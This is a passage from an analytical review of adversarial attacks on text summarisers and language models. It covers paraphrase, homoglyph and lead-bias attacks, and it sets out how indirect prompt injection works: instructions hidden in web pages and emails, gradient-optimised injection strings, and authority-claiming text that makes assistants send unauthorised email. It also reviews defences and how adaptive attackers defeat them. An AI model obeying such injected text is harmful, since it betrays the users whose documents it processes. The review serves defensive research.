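$D_0$ is the whole article, $D_i$ is the article without sentence $i$, $F$ is the summariser and $R$ is the ROUGE score against the reference summary. If the score falls from 45 to 30 without the third sentence, $G_3$ is −15. The printed algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, so important sentences get high positive scores. The attack then paraphrases the top 20% of sentences, up to five. That is three or four sentences in an average XSum article.

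This ranking needs a reference summary, which an attacker would not have for a new article, although they could probably use the original summary instead. Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss a fact that appears in two sentences, because the summariser can still get it from the other one.

The researchers attacked PEGASUS, a summariser from Google, on 1,000 XSum articles. They compared their ranking with two that don't use PEGASUS. One relies on tf-idf, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. The other, TextRank, favours sentences that resemble many others in the article. They also tried deleting the selected sentences or translating them into German and back. ROUGE fell by these amounts:

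| Change to the selected sentences | Ranked by tf-idf | Ranked by TextRank | Ranked by PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Deletion | 13.2 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Back-translation | 10.3 | 11.3 | 14.3 |

In their abstract, Li and Liu claim the "highest success rate" and the lowest rate of sentence substitution, but their results table contains neither rate. It lists only the similarity of the new sentences to the old ones and the drops in ROUGE, which don't show how many summaries the attack spoiled.

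Paraphrasing the sentences did about as much damage as removing them. If the paraphrases were accurate, PEGASUS failed to use information that was still in the article. But some paraphrases may have lost that information. The paraphrases had a similarity score of 72.8, compared with 75.8 for back-translation, which did less damage.

The choice of articles may also have exaggerated the effect. Li and Liu took them from XSum's training data, so PEGASUS had probably already been trained on them and their reference summaries. Its scores before the attack may have depended on wording from that training.

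### Eleven changes to the opening

News articles usually begin with the most important facts, and summarisers trained on them learn to draw heavily on the first sentences. Because of this lead bias, an attacker can choose what to alter without ranking words or sentences by importance. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Poojitha Thota and Shirin Nilizadeh alter the first two or three sentences of the first document in a set. Their example attacker plants false stories in several news outlets and wants to keep those stories out of the summaries that a fact-checking service reads.

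Within those sentences, they look for words that have a high tf-idf score and also occur in the summary. They then apply one of eleven changes:

- **Characters:** insert, delete or swap letters, or replace a letter with a homoglyph.
- **Words:** delete a word, replace it with a synonym, or write it in homoglyphs.
- **Sentences:** paraphrase a sentence, write it in homoglyphs, or move it to the end of its document.
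- **Documents:** move the first document to the end of the set.

Some of these attacks change the meaning. One of their examples is "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month." Deleting a letter changes her surname to "Weir", and the synonym attack replaces "hearing" with "listening".

The table shows how often summaries of Multi-News sets kept the lead sentence.

| Change | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
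|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.45% | 94.93% |
| Letter deleted | 17.43% | 92.13% | 91.45% | 92.9% |
| Letter replaced with homoglyph | 14.4% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 82.89% |
| Word deleted | 23.2% | 78.49% | 80.11% | 76.03% |
| Word replaced with synonym | 36.24% | 87.34% | 90.23% | 89.25% |
| Word in homoglyphs | 16.33% | 36.6% | 64.71% | 32.9% |
| Sentence paraphrased | 13.77% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 75.83% |
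| Sentence in homoglyphs | 11.63% | 37.32% | 67.49% | 28.76% |
| Sentence moved to the end | 20.2% | 28.71% | 34.62% | 16.4% |
| First document moved to the end | 10.92% | 21.73% | 19.02% | 11.93% |

These are the figures in the paper's results table. Its text lists three of BART's results in the wrong order, giving 20.2% for paraphrasing.

BART left most lead sentences out of its summaries after every type of change, even a missing letter, and T5 and PEGASUS did much the same. Typing errors and synonyms had little effect on the three chatbots, and paraphrases had somewhat more. Homoglyphs (lookalike characters) and changes in sentence position affected them far more.

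### When a summary counts as leaving a sentence out

Thota and Nilizadeh count an attack as successful when the altered lead sentences are not "present" in the summary. They don't state how they decide whether a sentence is present, or whether an attack counts as successful if the summary keeps one of three altered sentences.

The rule can't require an exact copy. GPT-3.5 writes summaries in its own words, so fewer than 92.7% of them would contain the lead sentence word for word. A looser rule might require a certain share of the sentence's words to appear in the summary, but software treats a word disguised with homoglyphs and its ordinary spelling as different words. If GPT-3.5 read a disguised sentence correctly and reported its content in ordinary letters, the sentence and the summary would share no words, and the attack would count as a success. This might explain part of the 37.32%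 for sentences in homoglyphs. It would explain less of the 36.6% for disguised words, since the rest of the sentence would still match.

The paper does include an example of a real omission. A news story reported that residents of the Russian city of Samara had been asked to shower in pairs to save water for World Cup visitors, and the original summary began with this request. After the attack replaced "save" with a lookalike, the summary covered only the water company's increased supply and the visitors' consumption.

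BART's ROUGE-1 score, which doesn't depend on the matching rule, fell from 0.325 to 0.172 after letter deletions, which suggests that its summaries did change. However, an appendix table gives separate ROUGE scores for summaries that kept the altered sentences, and all 66 are lower than the corresponding overall scores by exactly 0.03 for character and word changes, or exactly 0.12 for sentence and document changes. Separate measurements would not normally differ by a constant, so the paper's ROUGE scores are weak support for the exclusion figures.

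Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied the same eleven changes to nine models, including LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-3. They wanted to detect models that someone had corrupted through poisoned training data, and measured how much the changes raised each model's exclusion rate relative to its starting rate:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{exclusion after} - \text{exclusion before}}{\text{exclusion before}}$$

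Clean models averaged 3.0, so they left out the lead sentence about four times as often after a change. Poisoned models scored between about 8 and 11. The formula gives an average of 5.4 for BART and 3.6 for GPT-3.5 on the earlier Multi-News figures. But a rise from 5% to 20% gets the same score as a rise from 20% to 80%, so the clean models' average of 3.0 doesn't show how many lead sentences they left out. That average also combines recent models with BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

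### Moving a document

Moving the first document to the end had the largest effect on BART and all three chatbots, although it changes no words. It is doubtful whether this should count as an attack, because the articles in a Multi-News set cover the same event and have no correct order. After the move, another article comes first, and its opening sentence probably reports much the same news. A summary that uses that sentence instead may inform the reader just as well, but the attack still counts as a success under the exclusion measure.

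The test therefore mainly reveals lead bias. It would be an attack if someone could choose the order in which a system reads its sources, but the author of one article usually can't. Authors can move sentences within an article, and this also worked, but a claim at the end is less prominent for human readers too.

Truncation could also explain the results for BART, T5 and PEGASUS, which process only about the first 1,024 tokens of a document. Thota and Nilizadeh chose inputs close to this length, which should have kept the amount of lost text small. The chatbots accept much longer inputs, so truncation can't explain their results.

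Later studies disagree about how much order matters. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that language models' summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article they read first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) put left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles first and usually found a difference of less than 0.02 in ROUGE-1 for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Both findings can be true, because articles about one event share much of their vocabulary and a summary can follow one article instead of another without much change in ROUGE.

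Within a single document, the preference for the opening can be slight. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports average similarities of 0.828 to 0.860 between summaries and the beginning of their sources, compared with 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Larger models may also be less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports greater sensitivity in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost no effect when models reasoned at length before answering, though it tested general tasks rather than summarising.

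Summarising in stages is another remedy. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested five language models and found that all of them neglected speakers in the middle of a debate. Summarising parts of a debate separately and then combining the results consistently reduced this neglect. The method might also limit what an attacker gains by moving a sentence, but the study did not test attacks.

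### Homoglyphs and how to remove them

If an attacker replaces a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", the word looks the same to a reader, but the model may receive several rare tokens whose embeddings have little to do with the word's meaning. A careful reader could notice some substitutes, such as the Greek epsilon and iota that Thota and Nilizadeh used in place of "e" and "i".

The obvious defence is to convert the characters back before the model reads them. Ordinary Unicode normalisation gives different encodings of the same character a single form, but *Stringalign* (2026) explains that it can't do this for lookalikes because they are separate characters. Software can instead use Unicode's published lists of characters that people might confuse as a conversion table.

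*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses such a table in a detector of AI-generated text. Before splitting the text into tokens, the detector converts Cyrillic, Greek and stylised lookalikes to ordinary letters. It then standardises punctuation, removes accents and invisible characters, and tidies the spacing. This worked best when the researchers cleaned only the texts to be classified, because cleaning the training texts as well removed the disguised examples the detector could learn from.

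The table has to be complete. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested email fraud detectors on disguised messages. One detector caught 93.12% of the messages with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. Another caught about 99% in both cases.

Neither study tested a summariser, which has to reproduce names and quotations accurately. Removing accents would turn "Müller" into "Muller", and converting every Cyrillic lookalike would corrupt genuine Russian text. A summariser could limit the conversion to words that mix alphabets, but an attacker could then write a whole word in foreign lookalikes.

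### Relevance paraphrasing

In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) measured how stable language models are, without searching for the most harmful change. For each sentence of the reference summary, they found the article sentence with the most similar words, weighted by tf-idf, and had Llama-2-13B paraphrase it. This changes about four of the 33 sentences in an average CNN/DailyMail article and one of 19 in XSum.

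Four models were tested on two datasets, a news collection and posts from Reddit. The results for CNN/DailyMail and XSum were expressed as percentages of the score before paraphrasing. BERTScore compares texts using word embeddings, so synonyms count towards the score.

| Model | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-2, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | −7.4% | −21.2% | −0.3% | −2.8% |
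| GPT-3.5 | −8.8% | −23.7% | −0.7% | +16.2% |
| Dolly-v2-7B | −13.8% | −31.7% | −5.8% | +0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −6.8% | −27.7% | −0.5% | −3.7% |

Askari and colleagues conclude that language models "are not consistent summarizers", but ROUGE can fall without any loss of quality. In one article, Llama-2 changed "the deadly virus" to "the fatal infection". If the reference summary uses the original phrase, a summary that follows the paraphrase loses two matching words even though it reports the same fact. This would explain why ROUGE-2 fell so much further than BERTScore.

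The researchers also paraphrased the same number of randomly chosen, less relevant sentences. For Llama-2 on CNN/DailyMail, this lowered ROUGE-1 by only 1.6%, compared with 7.1% for relevant sentences. This shows that the choice of sentence matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary, because the relevant sentences are defined as those that share the most words with the reference.

Some paraphrases changed the facts. A Reddit user wrote that something had happened five years ago and added "im 18 now". In the paraphrase, the user was 18 when it happened. A correct summary of the paraphrase would have to repeat the mistake.

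GPT-3.5's gain on XSum may have nothing to do with paraphrasing. Askari and colleagues generated its summaries of the original articles in September 2023 and those of the paraphrased articles in December, and OpenAI updated the model regularly. When they repeated the test on a tenth of the articles, using the setting that makes outputs least random, the 16.2% gain became a 3.4% loss.

A summary generated before an attack and one generated after it could differ a great deal even if the attack had no effect, because a model's output can vary at random. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one CNN/DailyMail article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. The BERTScores against the reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

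Averages over thousands of articles are much steadier. When Askari and colleagues gave the models the same articles twice, average ROUGE-1 changed by at most 2.4%, and usually by less than 0.6%. Most of the drops on CNN/DailyMail are too large to be chance. Thota and Nilizadeh's 2024 paper doesn't include a repeat test, so differences of a point or two between its chatbot results could be chance.

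Student annotators also rated summaries from XSum and Reddit on a scale from 1 to 5. After paraphrasing, the relevance rating of GPT-3.5's XSum summaries fell from 4.38 to 3.72, although their ROUGE-1 score had risen. For Llama-2, relevance fell slightly on XSum, from 3.68 to 3.59, and rose on Reddit, from 3.90 to 4.12. The ratings suggest almost no loss for Llama-2 and a real loss for GPT-3.5, though the three-month gap also affects the ratings.

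Askari and colleagues also tested PEGASUS on XSum, where ROUGE-1 fell by 3.0%. Li and Liu's drop of 18.4 points is a relative fall of at least 18%, since ROUGE scores can't exceed 100. Their drop may have been larger because they chose sentences by their effect on PEGASUS itself, used a different paraphrasing model, and tested on training articles. They also changed more sentences, but that probably isn't the main reason, because when Askari and colleagues paraphrased three sentences per XSum article instead of one, Llama-2's loss grew only from 2.5% to 3.1%.

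### Paraphrases and noise in newer tests

In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training summarisers to withstand changes to their input. They added noise to articles by swapping letters and deleting words, replaced words with synonyms, or had a model paraphrase the text. They then measured how many word edits were needed to turn the original summary into the new one, relative to its length. The methods tested with BART on CNN/DailyMail include R3F, the noise-based training method that Chen and colleagues attacked, and SMART, which trains a model to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

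| Change to the article | Summary edited, R3F | Summary edited, SMART | Fall in ROUGE-L, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and deletions | 75% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Synonyms | 67% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 86% | 88% | 1.8% |

SMART made the summaries much more stable under noise and synonyms, but not under paraphrasing. The gap was similar for Mistral-7B on medical papers, where paraphrasing led to edits of 77% to 79% under every training method, compared with 14% to 25% for synonyms.

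The paraphrased summaries were not necessarily worse. BART's summaries kept almost the same ROUGE-L score against the reference, even though nearly nine-tenths of their wording had changed. Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles often copy phrases from the source, so rewording the source also rewords the summary. The attack would therefore do very well if any large change counted as a success, but would seem to fail if success required a lower ROUGE score.

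The same types of change still affect more capable models, at least when they answer questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes. Typing errors and other word-level noise lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. The paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, were not designed to cause mistakes, so an attacker who tried many versions of each question and kept the most harmful one would probably lower accuracy further.

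## Text inserted to instruct a language model that summarises

The attacks described so far interfere with how a summariser processes a document. When the summariser is a general language model, an attacker can instead leave the original sentences unchanged and add an instruction telling the model to do something else. Researchers call this prompt injection.

Inserted instructions work because the user's request and the document reach the model as one stream of text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues explain in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that the model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from the material to summarise.

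Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, where control tones travelled down the same line as the voices, so people who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models don't have a separate channel for instructions.

### How injection differs from replacing words

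SummAttacker, the word-replacement method of Chen and colleagues, needs the summariser's gradients and a second language model to suggest words. For a simple injection, the attacker only has to add text to something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In AI search, the page also has to be retrieved before the model sees it (*SearchInject*, 2026). The attacker usually doesn't know the user's exact request, so the added text has to work with many possible requests.

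An attacker who injects instructions usually wants particular content in the summary, as in Seq2Sick's targeted keyword attack. But the attacker can ask for that content directly, without searching for words that happen to trigger it.

A sentence addressed to an AI system looks out of place in a news article and is easier to notice than a replaced word, so attackers often hide it. This is easy on a web page, because its source code can contain text that the browser never displays.

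Unlike replacing a word, which can change what the document says, an injection leaves the original wording intact. A person viewing the page in a browser may therefore see no change, although the model receives a longer document. A ten-word injection would add about 1.4% to a 700-word article, well within SummAttacker's 5% budget.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested hidden instructions on about 280 web pages, half clean and half altered. (The text gives a total of 282, but the results count 140 altered pages.) Each altered page had an instruction hidden in one of eight places, chosen at random. These included code comments, transparent text, image descriptions and the metadata that describes a page to search engines. Verma and Yadav gave two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B IT, both the HTML source and the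 visible text, and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

Verma and Yadav read each summary to judge whether the injection had influenced it as intended. They also compared the summaries of the clean and altered versions of each page using ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Measure | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 41 of 140 (29.3%) | 22 of 140 (15.7%) |
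| Average ROUGE-L | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.698 | 0.695 |

The two similarity scores are poor indicators of how many injections a model followed. Llama followed almost twice as many as Gemma, yet the cosine similarities are practically the same. The study did not compare two summaries of the same clean page, so ordinary variation between summaries could account for much of the difference in wording.

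The manual judgements are more informative, but they count very different kinds of change. In one example, the hidden instruction asked for a summary in the style of a pirate. The model complied but still correctly reported that the page contained customer reviews full of business jargon.

Page metadata produced the most successes with Llama (17), followed by comments (12), transparent text (10) and hidden scripts (2). For Gemma, the numbers were 6, 7, 9 and 0, in the same order. These four methods account for every success, so the other four, including image descriptions, apparently produced none. The counts are not success rates, because they also depend on how many pages used each method.

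### Instructions already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had put online. In a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. With two further sources, they found 15,387 injections in total, most of them invisible to human visitors. Site owners wrote many of these to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person.

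The researchers then had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received every page in four formats, which gave the researchers 5,200 outputs to check by hand.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
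| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of the page's structure. HTML contains signs that a sentence is hidden, but once a program strips out the tags, that sentence looks like an ordinary part of the article. Small models were the most susceptible, following 8% of injections in plain text.

The runs failed mainly because the two longest formats exceeded some models' input limits. Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating the low rates for these formats as evidence of resistance. However, excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses. Runs on the small models failed most often, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

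Across all formats, the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%, far less often than in Verma and Yadav's study. The kind of instruction may explain part of the difference. A model can follow an instruction to write like a pirate and still summarise the page, but 99% of the injections found on the web tried to replace the model's task. Because 54 templates accounted for 95% of these injections, developers may also have trained their models to ignore the common ones.

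Models with unpublished weights, such as GPT, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small open models. In six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

### Optimising the inserted string

An attacker with access to the model's weights can search for a more effective string. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, look for one string that works with many requests and documents:

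$$\min_S \; \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log P(R_{n,m} \mid I_n, D_m, S)$$

$I_n$ is a user's request, $D_m$ is a document and $S$ is the inserted string. $R_{n,m}$ is the response the attacker wants, or its opening words. The loss falls as that response becomes more probable. Summing the loss over several requests and documents favours strings that don't depend on any one request or document.

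The search extends GCG, the chatbot attack that uses HotFlip-style swaps. It shortlists the 128 most promising replacements at each position, picks 256 swaps at random from the shortlists, and runs the model to measure their actual effect. It keeps the best swap and repeats this 1,000 times.

Liu, Yu and colleagues added momentum, which means that each round also uses the gradient from earlier rounds:

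$$G_t \leftarrow G_t + \delta G_{t-1}$$

With $\delta$ set to 1, a swap that looks promising in several successive rounds ranks higher than one that looks promising only once.

They optimised the strings on five examples, none of which included the request to summarise, and tested them on Llama-2-7B-chat with seven tasks, including summarising 200 Gigaword sentences. Each attack had one of three goals: a fixed response and nothing else, fixed content followed by an answer to the user, or an answer with the attacker's content worked into it. An attack with the first goal succeeded if the response matched the chosen phrase exactly. For the other two goals, the response had to contain a chosen keyword, and GPT-4 had to judge it relevant to the user's request.

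| Goal | Summarising, phrase or keyword present | Summarising, also relevant | All seven tasks, phrase or keyword present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response only | 36% | not applicable | 81% |
| Fixed content, then an answer | 68% | 66% | 37% |
| Content worked into the answer | 32% | 27% | 39% |

Summarising was the hardest task to attack for the first goal and the easiest for the second. A user who sees the attacker's message above a normal summary may have little reason to distrust the message. Handwritten injections failed every time in this test. The researchers attribute this to the injections' malicious goals; earlier tests had mostly asked the model to switch to another harmless task.

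The inserted strings were 150 tokens long, several times the length of a Gigaword sentence, so most of each altered document came from the attacker. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could detect their strings using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

Attackers can also optimise strings without gradients. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) does this by having the target model compare candidate strings. The method raised the success rate from 23.2% to 75.0% on GPT-4o and from 26.8% to 62.5% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in tests that were not specific to summarising.

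### Email assistants

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had models summarise long email threads and draft a reply. An attack counted as successful if the summary contained a link the attacker had chosen. The researchers compared five older handwritten methods, such as falsely announcing that the original task is complete, with a new one in which the inserted text is written as if it came from someone with authority.

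| Model | Best older method | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 68% |

Two newer models were also vulnerable. Inserted text that claimed authority succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over four tasks that included summarising emails and reviewing papers.

The success criterion may inflate the results for email. The inserted text imitated a message from an IT administrator, and a faithful summary of a thread might well mention such a message and its link. That summary would count as a successful attack even if the model had treated the message only as content to summarise. This could also explain why GPT-4o went from almost complete resistance to a 69% attack success rate.

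*LongPIBench* also tested strings optimised with GCG on Llama-3.1-8B. Strings optimised for each thread succeeded in 81% of cases. A reusable string succeeded in 71%, about the same as the 70% for claimed authority. With 100 threads per test, even the 11-point difference between per-thread strings and claimed authority is uncertain. Injections worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front. This is the opposite of what lead bias would suggest, so the best place for an instruction may differ from the best place for a fact.

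Attackers have more to gain when an email assistant can take actions as well as summarise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. At two of the four levels, a simulated assistant summarised the latest two or ten emails, one of which came from the attacker. An attack succeeded if it evaded the defences and made the assistant send an unauthorised email, regardless of what the summary contained.

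Fewer than 1% of submissions in the contest's main phase succeeded. That figure includes every failed attempt by participants who kept trying until something worked, so it understates the risk from a persistent attacker. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, 58% worked on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning.

### Marking the document as data

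Some defences are meant to show the model where the document begins and ends. Hines and colleagues tested three versions, which they call spotlighting. The simplest puts special symbols around the document. Another, datamarking, replaces every space in the document with a symbol and explains this in the prompt. The third encodes the whole document, for example in base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

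In their tests, the inserted text told the model to write only a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the document, putting symbols around the document halved the attack's success rate. Datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 made mistakes when decoding, and the researchers recommend encoding only for more capable models.

These rates use a strict criterion, under which an attack failed if the model mentioned the keyword but also summarised the document. Hines and colleagues suggest a looser measure, which counts any sign that the injection affected the output, and say that their defences showed the same trends on it.

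Google tested a similar defence that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it mostly preserved the quality of summaries, though it roughly doubled the number of tokens in the marked text. The defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's trigger phrases, whereas Hines and colleagues had supposed that marking helps by showing the model where the text came from.

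On *LongPIBench*'s email threads, injected text that claimed authority still succeeded in 90% to 98% of cases against simple defences: warnings in the prompt, symbols around the document or a reminder of the task after it. PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove the injected text, reduced the success rate to 45%. Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injections, reduced it to 40%.

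The size of these reductions is unclear. The paper gives 97% as the rate without a defence and names Llama-3.1-8B as the model used, but its main results give 70% for that model and 97% for Qwen3-8B. Meta SecAlign's training may therefore have reduced the rate from 70% to 40%.

### Detectors and persistent attackers

Another defence is to check the document for inserted instructions before summarising it. On the same email threads, eight of nine detectors either flagged at least 77% of harmless threads or missed at least 85% of attacks. The ninth flagged 43% of harmless threads and missed 21% of attacks.

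Detectors did better in the email contest. A language model instructed to look for injections caught 99.4% of the main-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, with no false alarms on the contest's harmless emails. An ordinary text classifier caught 60.4%. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the classifier and 506 to get past the language model. In a second phase with improved defences, nobody defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active.

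Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from real websites and trained a small detector on them. The detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among the general models. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Some general models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a user's task.

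Most of these tests use fixed attacks, but a real attacker can revise one that fails. *BrowseSafe++* tested injections against browser agents, which read web pages and act for a user. The injections succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but the average success rate was 78.79% after a program had repeatedly rewritten them using feedback from the agent. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly defeated 12 published defences against injections and other attacks on language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

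Training against such attackers helps but does not stop every attack. *SecPO* (2026) reports that this training reduced attack success about tenfold. In one set of tests, 75 of the 140 attacks that still worked also let the model complete the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget.

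These figures come from researchers' test set-ups, and a finished product may have extra protections or weaknesses. Public evidence about products can be scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published safety evaluation or independent test of the agent in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, although security researchers had already shown that malicious text on a web page could make it carry out commands.

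## What counts as a successful attack on a summary

An attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose summaries meet a stated criterion, so the same summaries can produce a high or low rate depending on the criterion. Researchers have looked for changed words, inserted keywords, lower ROUGE scores and, in Thota and Nilizadeh's tests, missing lead sentences. All these criteria count some harmless changes as successes and miss some harmful ones.

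### Comparing summaries position by position

Cheng and colleagues count a non-overlapping attack as successful if no word of the original summary stays in the same position, even if some of those words reappear elsewhere in the new one.

In one Seq2Sick example, replacing "asia" with "lynn" changed the summary from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Three of the five words in the new summary, "a", "the" and "world", also occur in the original summary. The attack still counts as successful because no word is in the same position in both. The 86.0% success rate on Gigaword is therefore an upper limit on how often Seq2Sick produced a summary that shared no words with the original.

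The test also does not measure the quality of the summaries. The source sentence is about Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad, whom neither summary mentions, and the original summary was already garbled. In another example, the source sentence reports that Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic has ordered most of his army units back to barracks, which may avert a NATO attack. Seq2Sick replaced "ordered" with the name "jean-sebastien", and the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". Every word is different, but the new summary is still loosely based on what the source sentence reports.

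### TextAttack's version, worked by hand

TextAttack tests for non-overlap in a slightly different way. It cuts the longer summary to the length of the shorter one and counts the positions at which the words differ. It then divides by the full length of the summary it is comparing against:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of differing positions}}{\text{number of words in the comparison summary}}$$

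The attack succeeds only if the score is exactly 1. The table shows how this criterion applies to Cheng and colleagues' three published examples and to three invented summaries, each compared with the original summary.

| Original summary | New summary | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| floods on yangtze river continue | severe floods on yangtze river continue (invented) | 5/5 | success |
| floods on yangtze river continue | flooding in water recedes in river | 5/5 | success |
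| milosevic orders army back to barracks | nato may not attack kosovo | 5/6 | failure |
| asia 's leaders are a man of the world | a vision for the world | 5/9 | failure |
| floods on yangtze river continue | floods on yangtze river continue killing thousands (invented) | 0/5 | failure |
| floods on yangtze river continue | no text at all (invented) | 0 | failure |

Adding "severe" at the front shifts every original word by one place, so the attack gets the full score even though the summary still contains the whole original. Adding a false claim at the end scores zero because the comparison stops after the fifth word.

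The Milosevic summary fails only because it is shorter than the original. It has five words, so it can differ from the original in at most five places, but the code divides by six. No attack that shortens the summary can succeed under this rule, however badly it distorts the content. An empty summary, arguably the worst result, scores the same as an unchanged one. Two of the three examples Cheng and colleagues chose to illustrate their attack would count as failures.

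TextAttack's black-box version of Seq2Sick also uses the score to guide its search, so it tends to favour replacements that add a word near the start of the summary over those that shorten the summary.

### The original summary or the reference

Cheng and colleagues compare the attacked summary with the model's original summary. TextAttack does this only in interactive mode, where a user types in a text to attack. When TextAttack runs through a dataset, its *Attacker Class* passes the dataset's own output to the attack, which for a summarisation dataset is the human-written reference.

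This can make the goal much easier to reach. Suppose the reference is "yangtze floods continue despite falling water" and the original summary is "floods on yangtze river continue". All five words of the original summary differ from the words in the same positions in the reference, so the score is 5/6 before the attacker changes anything. If an altered document leads the summariser to add "today" at the end, the score becomes 6/6 and the attack succeeds.

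If the summariser had written "today" from the start, TextAttack would probably not have attacked the document. According to its documentation, the library skips inputs that the model already gets wrong before it starts searching. That makes sense for a classifier with one right label, but it would treat a good summary as a failure because its words are in a different order from the reference's.

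Capital letters can have the same effect. According to its description, the function TextAttack uses to split a text into words also converts them to lower case, but the code doesn't. "Floods On Yangtze River Continue" therefore differs from the lower-case version at every position.

TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists two other goals for models that write text, and both also compare the output with the reference summary. One minimises BLEU, with a default target of zero. In the harbour bridge example, replacing "bridge" with "crossing" was enough to reach zero, unless the software smooths the score. The other maximises the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Inserting "not" and a space can reverse a summary's meaning but takes only four edits, while a harmless paraphrase may take dozens.

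### Looking for a keyword

A keyword test is simple to apply, and a summary is unlikely to pass it by chance if the attacker picks the keyword at random from a large vocabulary. In the earlier example, "yeltsin stays home after police arrest", the test detects a serious error.

An attack passes the keyword test if the summary contains the target words, whatever the summary says with them. "Police make no arrest" and "police officer suffers cardiac arrest" both contain "police" and "arrest", and either might be a correct summary of the altered document. "Officers detain yeltsin" would mislead readers as the attacker intended, but it fails the test because it contains neither keyword. An exact match would also reject "police arrested yeltsin", since "arrested" is a different word in the vocabulary.

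A keyword in the summary is better evidence of a successful attack when it could only have come from the attacker, such as a nonsense string specified in an injected instruction. Even then, the summary may mention the string to warn the reader about it.

### When ROUGE prefers the false summary

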